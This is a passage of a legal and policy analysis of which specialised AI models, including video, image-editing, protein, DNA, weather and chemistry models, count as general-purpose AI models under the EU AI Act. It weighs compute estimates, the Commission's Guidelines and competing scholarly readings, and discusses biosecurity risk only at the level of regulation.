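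Evidence that video models are general has become stronger since the Guidelines appeared. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (September 2025), Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the company's Veo 3 model a starting image and a written instruction, then examined the resulting video. They assessed 62 tasks qualitatively and measured performance on seven others. Veo 3 could often outline objects, detect edges, edit pictures and solve simple visual puzzles without having been trained specifically for any of these tasks. Given ten attempts at each small maze, it solved 78% of them, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Ten attempts is generous, and Veo 3 may not be competent at many of these tasks. But the range of tasks is much wider than "making videos" suggests, and it grew between two versions with the same type of output.

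Stable Video Diffusion animates a still picture and takes no written instructions. Its reported chip-hours are the same as those of Model B, the image generator in the Commission's annex, but it fails the criterion because it is not a text-to-video model. However, Stability AI built it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, its own text-to-image model. If the lifecycle rule makes both of them stages of one model, Stable Video Diffusion might count as general-purpose because of the earlier model's ability to generate images from text, which it no longer has. It would fit Article 3(63) better to judge each released version by what it can do, and to use the lifecycle rule only to decide how the duties apply over time.

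The Commission's two remaining media examples are a model that increases the resolution of images and one that fills in damaged or missing parts. Both are outside the definition if they can do nothing else, which is sensible. But the Commission says they meet the criterion because they "can generate images", which was enough in the April draft. The final criterion requires text-to-image generation, which an ordinary upscaler cannot do, so the explanation was probably left over from the draft. A plain upscaler is outside the definition either way, but the mismatch leaves it unclear whether "text-to-image" includes models that start from an existing picture.

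That question matters for editing models such as FLUX.1 Kontext, from the German company Black Forest Labs. A user gives the model a photograph and an instruction, such as removing a car, turning the scene into a watercolour or changing the words on a sign. In June 2025 the company released an open version with 12 billion parameters, which it trained only to turn one image into another, not to make images from text alone. The company has not published the training compute.

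An editor that follows open-ended instructions, such as Kontext, should count as a general-purpose AI model if its compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Its provider could argue that it is just a retouching tool, close to the Commission's upscaling and inpainting examples, but it can make both small repairs and complete transformations, depending on what the user asks for in ordinary words. The Commission's reason for including text-to-image models applies here too. The draft also supports this reading, because it described the excluded upscaler as one that could not "generate images given a text description". An editor that offered only a fixed menu of repairs probably should not count.

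The classification is separate from the Act's new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Mayer Brown reports that providers had to comply with the ban by 2 December 2026.

### How many tasks make a wide range?

In these examples, what a model can do competently matters more than its type of output. The excluded models used ten times the threshold amount of compute, so extra compute cannot make a narrow model general. Judging models by what they can do works well for clear cases such as plain transcription. It is much less reliable for Whisper, Seed-Coder or an editing model, because the Commission does not specify how many tasks make a wide range or how narrowly to define each task.

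The number of tasks a model performs depends on how the tasks are divided. Whisper performs one task if "processing speech" is a single task, four if each function counts separately, and close to 200 if transcription from each language and translation from each language are all separate tasks. Black Forest Labs tested its image editing model Kontext in five categories (local changes, global changes, changes to lettering, copying a style from a reference picture, and copying a character from one), but all five could also be counted as one task, "editing".

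The European Commission uses broad categories when it excludes a model. It describes "playing chess or video games" as a narrow set of tasks, even though a racing game and a strategy game require different skills. But almost any model looks narrow if the description is broad enough. Even a chatbot could be described as only "generating text". The phrases in the Commission's examples therefore summarise its conclusions but don't show how it reached them.

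The Commission's treatment of music is the hardest to reconcile with its treatment of images. A user can ask a music model for a funeral march, a jingle or a lullaby, much as they can ask an image model for a poster or a diagram. Recital 99 lists audio alongside images. The best defence of the distinction is that pictures have more uses, because they can instruct, document and advertise as well as entertain, whereas people mostly listen to music. That argument is reasonable, but the Commission does not make it, and anyone making it would also have to explain why varied uses matter less for code.

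The Austrian regulator RTR lists the Act's factors for deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier, which include how many tasks the model can perform without additional training and how well it can learn new, distinct ones. By analogy, a regulator applying the basic definition should count what the released model can already do, not what others could train it to do later. So it wouldn't matter that another developer could fine-tune Mellum into a chat assistant. But the Act sets no minimum number of tasks for the systemic-risk tier either.

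Lawyers have not supplied a more precise test. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), by the law firm Weil, tells clients that a general-purpose model must not be "limited to a narrow function", but defining a function is as difficult as counting tasks. The ability tests that Burden and colleagues propose would avoid counting and separate Voxtral from Whisper quite well. But they would probably exclude most image models, which the Commission wants to include, and Article 3(63) refers to tasks rather than abilities.

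A more practical test may be who chooses the task. The developers of a transcriber, an upscaler or a completion model choose it during training, and users supply only the material. With a chatbot, a coding agent, an image generator or an instruction-following editor, users choose the task when they write the request. This distinction matches nearly all the Commission's examples and requires no counting. It does not explain the exclusion of music models, whose users also write open-ended requests, so the Commission would have to include those models or give a separate reason for excluding them.

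The exception applies to a model that can *only* do a narrow set of things well, so any such test would also need evidence that the model lacks other abilities, which is difficult to prove. Wiedemer and colleagues found Veo 3's abilities by testing for them, but a provider that benefits from a narrow classification has little reason to run such tests. The AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, but a provider could object that this power does not extend to a model whose status is disputed.

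## Do protein and DNA models count?

Code, speech, image and video models mostly produce outputs that the Commission's criterion mentions. Biological sequence models produce strings of amino acids or DNA letters, so their developers could conclude from the output check alone that Chapter V does not apply to them. The debate over whether that is right centres on two models, ESM3 and Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, released the protein model ESM3 in June 2024. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released the DNA model Evo 2 in February 2025.

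### How ESM3 and Evo 2 work

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, a model that handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together, each as a separate "track" of tokens. In the sequence track, each token stands for one amino acid. In the structure track, each token stands for the local shape around an amino acid and comes from a set of 4,096. The function track encodes keywords from databases that describe what known proteins do.

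During training, the developers hide a random share of the tokens and the network has to restore them. The quantity that training reduces is

L = −E[ (1/|m|) × Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens) ]

where m is the set of hidden positions, the sum runs over every position i in that set, and x_i is the correct token there. E is the average over many proteins and many choices of what to hide. L falls as the network gives the correct tokens a higher probability.

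The hidden share varies from a few tokens to whole tracks, so the network learns to complete any track from any mixture of the others, which lets it perform a range of tasks. It can predict a structure from a sequence, or generate a sequence that should fold into a given structure, which biologists call inverse folding. A user can also fix the positions of a few atoms, such as a site that must bind calcium, and have the model design a whole protein around them. Hayes and colleagues used ESM3 to shorten the digestive enzyme trypsin from 223 amino acids to 150 while keeping the geometry of its active site, although they report only computer predictions for that design. They did test designs for fluorescent proteins in the laboratory. One glowed brightly and shared only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known fluorescent protein, a difference they equate with more than 500 million years of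 natural evolution.

Evo 2 is closer in design to the language model behind a chatbot. It predicts the next nucleotide, one of the four letters of DNA, from up to a million earlier ones. Its training data are genomes from across the living world, including bacteria, plants and animals. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of a whole sequence:

p(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

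Researchers can compare this probability for a gene with and without a mutation. A sharp drop suggests that such changes have rarely survived evolution and that the mutation is harmful. Researchers can also sample from the model one nucleotide at a time to produce new DNA, up to the length of a small bacterial genome. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a Joint Research Centre survey of 480 biological models, gives Evo 2 as an example of a "hybrid" that both predicts and generates, and notes that such models are still few.

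### Which versions pass the compute test?

Both models come in several sizes, which differ a great deal in compute:

| Version | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Training compute (FLOP) | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM3, open | 1.4 billion | about 300 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | Download, for non-commercial use |
| ESM3, medium | 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | Online access only |
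| ESM3, large | 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Online access only |
| Evo 2, 7B | 7 billion | about 2.4 trillion | about 1.0 × 10^23 | Free download |
| Evo 2, 40B | 40 billion | about 9.3 trillion | about 2.2 × 10^24 | Free download |

The compute figures for ESM3 come from its developers. Those for Evo 2 are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token, which is only approximate because Evo 2 is not a standard transformer.

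The training compute figure for the open version of ESM3 matters most because anyone can download that version, but legal papers disagree on it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. It concludes that even this version exceeds the threshold by an order of magnitude. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) instead gives 10^24 FLOP for the large version.

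Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, is right. The numbers that Qureshi and colleagues give for the smallest version do not fit together:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 165 times less than the compute they report. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would have to process around 127 trillion tokens to use 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The mistake probably comes from a sentence in the preprint by Hayes and colleagues that gives both the compute and the 771 billion tokens. That sentence describes "ESM3 at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale's website also lists 10^24 FLOP alongside the 98 billion parameters of its largest model.

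The supplement to the final paper, Hayes (2025), *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, lists two training configurations for the smallest size. One ran for 50,000 steps and used 6.72 × 10^20 FLOP, and the other ran for 200,000 steps and used 2.7 × 10^21. The open version corresponds to the longer run, because Hayes elsewhere gives its training as 300 billion tokens and up to 200,000 steps. According to the supplement, the 771 billion figure is roughly the number of *unique* tokens in the largest model's training data. That model processed many of them more than once, for a total of about 1.8 trillion, and compute depends on this total.

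The open version of ESM3 therefore used about a thirty-seventh of the threshold amount, and the medium version about a quarter. Each size had its own training run, so the large version's compute doesn't count toward either of them. A separate network that turns structure tokens into atomic coordinates adds some operations, but it has only about 600 million parameters and would have to process some 27 trillion tokens to bring the open version up to the threshold. The open version would also have fallen below the threshold of 10^22 FLOP that the AI Office proposed in April 2025.

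The correction changes the legal argument because, if the open version fails the criterion on compute as well as on output, it no longer matters to the criterion whether amino acids are a language. The open version could then count only under the exception in paragraph 20 of the Guidelines, or if the Court of Justice reads Article 3(63) more broadly than the Commission does. Qureshi and colleagues chose to study this version because it is the one a malicious user could most easily copy and run. If anything, the correction strengthens their main conclusion that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

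Only one version of ESM3 is above the threshold, and users can reach it only through an online service, where the company can filter requests. The 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 is well above the threshold and free to download. The 7-billion-parameter version is almost exactly at the threshold, and an estimate with a 30% margin of error is too imprecise to show whether it is above or below.

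### Is a protein sequence a language?

Hopkins argues that the largest biological models already meet the Commission's criterion. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A model meets the criterion if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language.
2. Training the large version of ESM3 took more than 10^23 FLOP.
3. Amino-acid sequences are a language, in which different combinations carry different meanings.
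4. The word "language" in the Guidelines is not limited to human language.

If all four steps hold, the large version of ESM3 meets the criterion, and so does the larger version of Evo 2, since Hopkins makes the same claim for DNA.

The dispute is about steps 3 and 4. Step 3 reflects how many biologists talk. Hayes and colleagues describe a growing consensus that "a fundamental language of protein biology" underlies the sequences. Ruiz Serra and colleagues use the phrase "language of life" and assign each level of biology its own vocabulary and grammar. The comparison also has a technical basis, because methods that engineers developed for text work well on proteins with few changes.

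But this use of "language" is very broad. Ruiz Serra and colleagues include gene expression states and tissue features among the vocabularies. If any data with regular patterns counted as language, chess notation and sheet music would too, and the requirement would exclude almost nothing. The Commission would also have had no reason to name images and video separately.

Step 4 is correct that the Guidelines do not specify human language. Hopkins points out that the narrower term "natural language" appears only in a non-exhaustive list of examples. The Commission's treatment of code supports this reading more strongly than Hopkins claims. Programming languages are artificial, so if code counts as text, "language" in the criterion must cover at least some artificial notations.

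The main obstacle to counting protein and DNA models is the Commission's reason for the language requirement, which is that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Qureshi and colleagues conclude from this, and from the reference to text and speech, that the Commission means human language. Hopkins replies that ESM3 does all three in its own medium. The developers' experiments allow a partial check of this claim.

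The claim about knowledge is the best supported. For the open version, the developers removed viral proteins and certain toxins from the training data as a precaution against misuse. With this filtering, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for other proteins. The unfiltered model had evidently stored information about viral proteins that the filtered one lacked.

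There is less evidence of reasoning. Hayes reports tests in which fine-tuned versions of ESM3 generated a structure before the sequence, which the developers call a chain of thought. The medium version solved 42% of a set of difficult design problems this way, compared with 37% when it produced the sequence directly. For the large version, the difference was about one percentage point, within the margin of error. Intermediate steps can evidently help, but only with proteins, whereas people can reason in language about almost any subject.

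Communication is the weakest of the three. A biologist who wants to know what an ESM3 sequence does has to run it through other software or make the protein in a laboratory. Nobody can use amino acids to ask a question, explain a decision or tell a colleague what to change. Programmers do all of this with code and its comments, which is a good reason to treat code, but not protein sequences, as language.

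ESM3 does process a little English, however. Its function track uses 68,103 keywords of one or two words each, which the developers took from written descriptions in protein databases, although Qureshi and colleagues write that the model receives no human-language input at any stage. Users can include keywords in a prompt, and the model can predict keywords for an unfamiliar protein. The open version lacks the 9,462 keywords that the developers associated with viruses and toxins.

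A legal argument that ESM3 therefore generates text would probably fail, because the model selects labels from a fixed list and cannot form a sentence.

Even if step 4 is accepted, the Commission could still exclude ESM3 from the general-purpose category as too narrow, as it does transcription models. The language argument would mainly mean that the provider has to explain why a protein model is narrow, whereas at present the AI Office would have to explain why it is general. Either way, the outcome depends on how general a model can be within one field.

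### Can a model be general within one field?

The other argument for inclusion relies on the words of Article 3(63), with paragraph 20 as its way into the Guidelines. Hopkins and Qureshi and colleagues each give a version of it, which comes down to these steps:

1. A general-purpose AI model needs significant generality, competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and fitness for many downstream uses.
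2. The tasks do not have to come from different fields.
3. ESM3 competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks in protein science.
4. Developers can integrate ESM3 into many kinds of downstream system.

Step 4 is the easiest to accept. Qureshi and colleagues consider it plainly true, since other software can use ESM3's output to rank mutations, screen candidates or design new proteins. Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* mentions applications as different as cancer treatment and carbon capture. The text is promotional, but proteins do have uses in both areas.

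Hopkins extends the point about integration, arguing that even narrow biological models should qualify if they work well in combination. For example, one model might generate a viral genome and another predict its virulence. Such combinations matter for assessing risk, but the argument is a poor reading of the definition. A model must be able to perform a wide range of tasks as well as fit into larger systems, and it does not become general because another model can use its output. Otherwise, the transcription model in the Commission's example would qualify once it was connected to a chatbot.

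#### Does ESM3 perform many tasks competently?

The developers tested several of ESM3's abilities against specialised programs. For structure prediction, the scores below measure how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO and CASP14 are standard collections of test proteins. The design task is to create a new protein that holds a given binding site in place, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of 128 attempts succeeds.

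| Test | ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | ESM3, large | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure prediction, CAMEO | 0.80 | 0.88 | AlphaFold2: 0.90 |
| Structure prediction, CASP14 | 0.62 | 0.72 | AlphaFold2: 0.86 |
| Design around a binding site, after fine-tuning | 19% | 66% | RFdiffusion: 48% |

The large version of ESM3 is clearly competent at more than one task. It comes close to AlphaFold2 on one of two sets of structures and beats RFdiffusion at design, though on a test created by ESM3's developers. The smallest version is much less convincing. It predicts many structures reasonably well but solves only about 20% of design problems, and only 15% without fine-tuning. Qureshi and colleagues correctly observe that the core functions are the same at every size, but having a function is not enough, because Article 3(63) requires a model to perform its tasks competently.

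It is harder to say whether the tasks are distinct. Qureshi and colleagues list five:

- generating new sequences
- predicting structures
- inverse folding
- annotating function
- designing proteins step by step

The five tasks differ considerably for users. A researcher who wants to know the shape of an existing protein has a different problem from one who needs an enzyme that does not exist yet. All five could be described as "completing a partial description of a protein", which is what ESM3 learned to do in training. But the training objective cannot show that a model is narrow, because everything a chatbot does could be described as predicting the next token.

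ESM3 resembles an image generator more than it resembles Whisper in that the user chooses the task, by deciding what to fill in and what to leave blank. The Commission's argument that image models are flexible enough to count applies quite well to ESM3, whose output might be a drug, a sensor or an industrial catalyst. The main difference from an image generator is that prompting ESM3 requires some knowledge of biology, but Article 3(63) does not require a model to be usable by laypeople.

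Evo 2 covers more of biology than ESM3 does, because DNA encodes both proteins and the signals that control when cells make them. But ESM3 has a better claim to breadth of tasks, because its users can directly specify a desired protein shape. Evo 2's users can't do this. They supply DNA and receive either more DNA or a probability.

Many other protein models have a weaker case than either of them. *ESM Cambrian*, from Biohub, the research organisation that now hosts the ESM models, announces the ESMC family of models, which has up to 6 billion parameters and a licence that allows commercial use. Training the largest ESMC model would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 2.8 trillion tokens. But developers use ESMC mainly to turn proteins into lists of numbers, which they then use to train a program for a particular purpose. ESMC may end up in more products than ESM3 while performing fewer complete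 tasks itself.

The same difficulty arises with ESM-1b, an older model in the family. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* calls it "general-purpose", but also explains that later variants extended it to further tasks. If only the abilities of the released model count, those variants are little evidence of how general ESM-1b itself is.

#### Do the tasks have to come from different fields?

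The simplest argument for step 2 is that Article 3(63) refers to distinct tasks and does not mention fields. Recital 98 supports it. Every version of ESM3, including the open one, has more than a billion parameters, and the developers trained all of them by self-supervision. The open version's 300 billion training tokens are few compared with the trillions behind the Commission's reference models, but the recital's "large amount of data" has no fixed meaning and could reasonably be judged against other protein models. Annex XIII, which guides designation for the upper tier, lists biological sequences among a model's possible types of input and output.

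Some specialists also call biological models general-purpose. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, places ESM3 and Evo 2 in a category called "general-purpose models", together with the most advanced language models. Epoch AI describes this as a mixed category and was not applying EU law, so the label carries little legal weight. It does show that the term is not used for biological models only by lawyers who want to extend the Act.

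Recital 99 and the Commission's exclusions support the opposite view. The recital's examples come from text and media, and the Commission uses broad categories when it excludes a model. One category is models of weather or "physical systems", which Qureshi and colleagues think closely matches ESM3. If "video games" is narrow, the Commission could easily say the same of "protein science".

Qureshi and colleagues also argue from the example of the music model that sings a user's lyrics. They reason that if a model with narrow human-language abilities does not qualify, a model with none plainly cannot. This does not follow, because the music model fails to qualify due to its narrow range of tasks, not its output. A protein model could perform many tasks without any language abilities.

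A better objection is that if variety within one field is enough for "significant generality", the phrase adds nothing to "a wide range of distinct tasks". Courts usually prefer an interpretation that gives each phrase some effect. One possible answer is that generality means flexibility, the ability to take on requests the developers did not plan for. A model with a long but fixed list of functions would then lack generality, while ESM3, which accepts any combination of partial information about a protein, might have it. This reading is plausible, though no court or authority appears to have adopted it.

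Ruiz Serra and colleagues offer some evidence against calling today's models general. They describe current systems as still organised around isolated tasks, and treat "generalist biological AI", which would model DNA, RNA, proteins and cells in a single framework, as a future goal. But this goal is far more ambitious than the standard in Article 3(63). A language model can count as general-purpose under the Act without being able to simulate a cell or do most other things experts hope for.

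Recital 98 cannot settle the question in favour of inclusion either. If it were applied mechanically, a chess model with a billion parameters and enough training games would count as general.

### What have lawyers and the Commission concluded?

Three analyses address biological models directly, and all find that the rules fit these models badly. The earliest, *Biological tools and the EU AI Act* by Moulange, Nelson and Wünn, appeared in January 2025, before the Commission had published a draft of its Guidelines. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the paper concluded that the Act does not easily accommodate foundation models that specialise in one domain. The difficulty therefore began with the Act, and the Guidelines made it worse.

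Hopkins (November 2025) finds that the Guidelines appear to exclude biological models, and that companies may reasonably conclude the Act does not apply to them. But Hopkins thinks the existing texts could be read to include these models, and wants the AI Office to confirm this for the whole class because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and miss some models. The law firm CMS repeated this account a month later in *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025), without adding its own interpretation.

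Qureshi and colleagues see little room in the Guidelines for reading "language" as anything other than human language, and they find the Act ambiguous about generality within a domain. Even so, they believe the Commission could classify ESM3 as general-purpose by relying directly on Article 3(63). They therefore disagree with Hopkins mostly about the word "language". Both consider it legally possible for a model that is general within biology to count as general-purpose, which is the more important question.

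The Commission does not appear to have said whether ESM3, Evo 2 or any similar model is general-purpose. The closest thing to a statement is the report by Ruiz Serra and colleagues, most of whom work for the Commission. They thank staff in the department that houses the AI Office for feedback, but the report does not apply Article 3(63) to any model and carries the usual notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

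Ruiz Serra and colleagues find that the AI Act presupposes methods for evaluating biological foundation models that nobody has yet developed. If the AI Office wanted to show that ESM3 performs its tasks "competently", it would have no accepted standard to use. It could rely on the developers' benchmarks, but Ruiz Serra and colleagues warn that benchmark scores alone only partly show how well such models work in practice.

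### Which reading is stronger?

The Guidelines are clearly better read as excluding protein and DNA models. The open and medium versions of ESM3 meet neither the compute criterion nor the output criterion. The large version of ESM3 and the larger Evo 2 model meet the compute criterion, but they do not generate language in the sense that the Commission's reasons support. An AI Office official could still use the exception in paragraph 20 to include ESM3, but would have to argue against the overall approach of the Commission's own Guidelines.

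The Act itself supports a different answer for the largest models. Article 3(63) requires a range of tasks and does not mention language or separate fields. Recital 98 and Annex XIII support including these models, whereas recital 99 only gives a typical example. On these texts, the case for treating the large ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model is somewhat stronger than the case against. The larger Evo 2 is less clear because it performs fewer kinds of task, but including it is at least as defensible as excluding it. The case against including the open version of ESM3 is stronger than the case for it, because its competence at protein design is doubtful.

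Neither providers nor regulators can safely rely on any of this. The ordinary meaning of "general-purpose" still counts against including a model that is useless outside biology. The Court of Justice might also hesitate to uphold a fine against a company that had followed the Commission's published guidance, even though that guidance does not bind the Court.

A ruling may not come soon. ESM3 and Evo 2 were available before August 2025. If the Act covers them and their providers had placed them on the EU market by then, those providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Biohub now offers ESMFold2, which predicts and designs protein structures, on its *AI models* page. If a newer model like this counts as general-purpose and first reached the EU market after August 2025, its provider had to comply from the day of release.

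## Do other scientific models count, and does adding a language model change the answer?

The European Commission places a model trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" outside the definition, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. It treats a model trained to play chess or video games the same way. Its examples do not include protein or DNA models.

These models are excluded mainly because their output is the wrong kind for the criterion. The Commission adds that if such a model can do only a narrow set of things competently, this "confirms" the result. Narrowness is therefore only a supporting reason for excluding a weather model, whereas it was the whole reason for excluding the transcription model in an earlier example. A provider or regulator who showed that a weather model was broad would still have to rely on the exception in paragraph 20.

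The Commission does not define "physical systems". Taken literally, the phrase covers most of natural science, but next to "weather patterns" it more naturally means simulation, in which a model uses a system's present state to predict how the system will behave.

### Weather, materials and chemistry

Microsoft's Aurora (2025) is a weather model with 1.3 billion parameters. It learned to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones, and Microsoft then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. Pretraining took about two and a half weeks on 32 Nvidia A100 chips. With the Commission's assumptions for that chip, the hardware method gives

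32 × (1.5 × 10^6) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 7 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a fourteenth of the threshold, so Aurora fails the criterion on compute as well as output. Wave and pollution forecasting are arguably distinct tasks with different customers, but both fit easily within the Commission's broad category.

Meta's Universal Models for Atoms (UMA, 2025) is a harder case. UMA estimates the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, which researchers use to simulate battery materials, catalysts and drug molecules. The medium version has 1.4 billion parameters, of which about 50 million are active for any one structure. Meta would have needed about 56,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation to pass 10^23 FLOP. Even then, UMA would not meet the Commission's output requirement, because it produces numbers. It has many uses, but each relies on the same estimates of energy and forces.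 Article 3(63) requires a wide range of tasks, so UMA is probably outside the Act's definition as well as the Commission's criterion.

IBM's chemistry model SMI-TED has 289 million parameters and was trained on 91 million molecules, or about 4 billion tokens. One pass through that data takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, so IBM would need more than 14,000 passes to reach the threshold. The model takes SMILES as input and produces it as output. SMILES is a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters (ethanol is "CCO"). If a provider built a much larger model of this kind, someone might argue that SMILES is a language, and the answer would be much the same as for amino acids.

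All three models are therefore outside the definition. A model of a physical or game world can still fall within it, depending on the type of output. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a video world that the user can explore. If its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, it meets the criterion as a text-to-video model, whereas a model that only plays games does not.

### Models trained on both text and molecules

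Some developers train one model to handle both scientific data and ordinary language. Google's TxGemma (2025), a family of models for drug development, is an example. Google made it by fine-tuning its Gemma 2 language models on data about molecules, proteins, diseases and cell lines. A user can supply a molecule and ask, for instance, whether it is likely to cross the blood-brain barrier. The largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens:

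6 × (27 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute was therefore about twenty times the threshold before Google added any drug data. The criterion does not depend on how much of the compute went into science.

TxGemma has a prediction version and a conversational version. The conversational version can explain and discuss its answers, and is clearly a general-purpose AI model. The prediction version also generates text, but mostly as short answers in a set format. It might qualify for the exception as a narrow tool if judged alone, although it covers dozens of tasks.

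The Commission would probably assess TxGemma together with Gemma 2, because under its lifecycle rule TxGemma is a later stage of the same model. Google's duties for Gemma 2 therefore extend to TxGemma.

This rule can also delay those duties. In its answers to stakeholders, the European Commission accepts that the August 2027 deadline for older models may also cover a version released now, if it was developed from a model on the market before August 2025. A company could add a new scientific ability to its 2024 language model in late 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

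The outcome is different when someone other than the language model's original developer trains it on scientific data. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, released ether0 in June 2025. It built ether0 by further training a 24-billion-parameter language model from Mistral on 640,730 chemistry problems covering 375 tasks. Ether0 reasons in English and answers with a molecule. FutureHouse warns users that ether0 is not a general-purpose chemistry model.

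That warning does not decide the legal question. Ether0 generates text, and Mistral's model would have passed the compute threshold after training on about 700 billion tokens. Users can also ask ether0 for many kinds of molecule in ordinary words. The best argument for an exception is that ether0 reasons in language but always gives a chemical structure as its final answer, so it hardly uses language to communicate. It is probably a general-purpose AI model, but less clearly so than TxGemma's conversational version.

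Even so, FutureHouse may have no duties as its provider. The European Commission generally treats a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even if Mistral's model had used only 10^23 FLOP, FutureHouse would have needed to train on about 230 billion tokens to pass that threshold, or some 360,000 for each chemistry problem, which is unlikely. Mistral's duties cover only the model it released, so perhaps nobody has to document what FutureHouse added.

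However, the one-third rule is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. FutureHouse reports that ether0 outperforms leading general models at designing molecules, so the AI Office could reasonably argue that the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities despite the modest compute.

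### A language model that uses a scientific model as a tool

A language model can also send requests to a separate scientific model and interpret the results. In Google's research assistant Agentic-Tx, for example, a Gemini model can call 18 tools, including TxGemma. Applying the Act to such an arrangement requires distinguishing the models from the system that contains them.

Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act defines systems but not models. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic and official documents and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface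 that processes inputs and outputs.

Under that definition, a chatbot connected to a protein model is one system containing two models. Connecting them does not make the protein model general-purpose or add its training compute to the chatbot's.

Merging a language model and a scientific model into a single network can trigger the systemic-risk presumption, because the European Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For example, merging a language model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a DNA model the size of the larger Evo 2 (about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP) would bring the total to about 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer instead connected the same two models through a programming interface, neither would reach the threshold, even if users could do the same things with them.

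#### Does the tool count in the language model's risk assessment?

It should, provided the language model is in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists a model's "access to tools" and "novel or combined modalities" among the factors that influence systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits its signatories to evaluating a model's "affordances" where they are relevant to a risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives access to tools as an example. Signatories must also tell the AI Office how they assume others will integrate the model into systems, and how uncertain those assumptions are.

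These commitments cover tools the provider can foresee, but they are weaker for tools others connect after release. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, a provider that runs its own system must monitor the model as part of that system. To monitor the model in other companies' systems, the provider relies on less direct methods such as user feedback, incident reports and public forums. A provider could hardly test its model with every scientific program someone might connect, but it could test the model with a few capable programs of each kind.

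It is less clear how much of the danger to attribute to the language model, which matters because a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The language model has contributed little if an expert could get the same dangerous design directly from the scientific model, but much of the risk comes from the language model if a novice could get the design only because the language model chose the program, prepared the input and corrected the errors. A useful evaluation would compare what people achieve with the scientific model alone and with both models.

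In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues cite early signs that language models can help users operate biological models. But none of the small studies available to them had assessed how "stacking" language models, biological models and laboratory robots changes the risk. Assessing a language model by itself could miss most of what the combination can do.

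The provider also has limited options for reducing the risk. It can train the language model to refuse certain requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or restrict access to vetted users, but it cannot add safeguards to someone else's protein model. The provider of that protein model has no duty under Chapter V to add them if the model is outside the definition.

If the language model is general-purpose but below the systemic-risk tier, its provider does not have to assess these risks. However, the model's access to tools could be a reason to move it into that tier. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page includes the tools a model can access among the criteria for designation, and the Commission says that tool use "can be decisive". In an earlier set of answers, the Commission also recognised that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "scaffolding",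 the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The Commission could therefore consider a scientific tool when it designates a language model, even though it could not designate the tool itself.

### Several narrow models in a chain

Developers can also connect scientific models without a language model. In Hopkins's example, a viral genome generator feeds a virulence predictor. Hopkins's case for counting such narrow models as general-purpose depends on a comparison with image models, which the Commission includes because their output is flexible. Hopkins reasons that a narrow biological model's output is flexible in the same way, because other models can use it for many purposes.

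The comparison is not convincing. An image generator can produce a poster, a diagram or a portrait on its own. The virulence predictor only predicts virulence, and any wider range of tasks comes from the other models in the chain.

The wording of Article 3(63) also counts against Hopkins, because "and" makes integration an additional requirement, not a substitute for generality. If a model qualified just because it could be combined with others, the words about generality and tasks would have almost no effect, since developers can combine nearly any model with others.

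The Act addresses breadth at the system level in Article 3(66), but this does not help Hopkins. The article defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. A chain made only of narrow models contains no such model, so it does not meet this definition either, however many purposes it serves.

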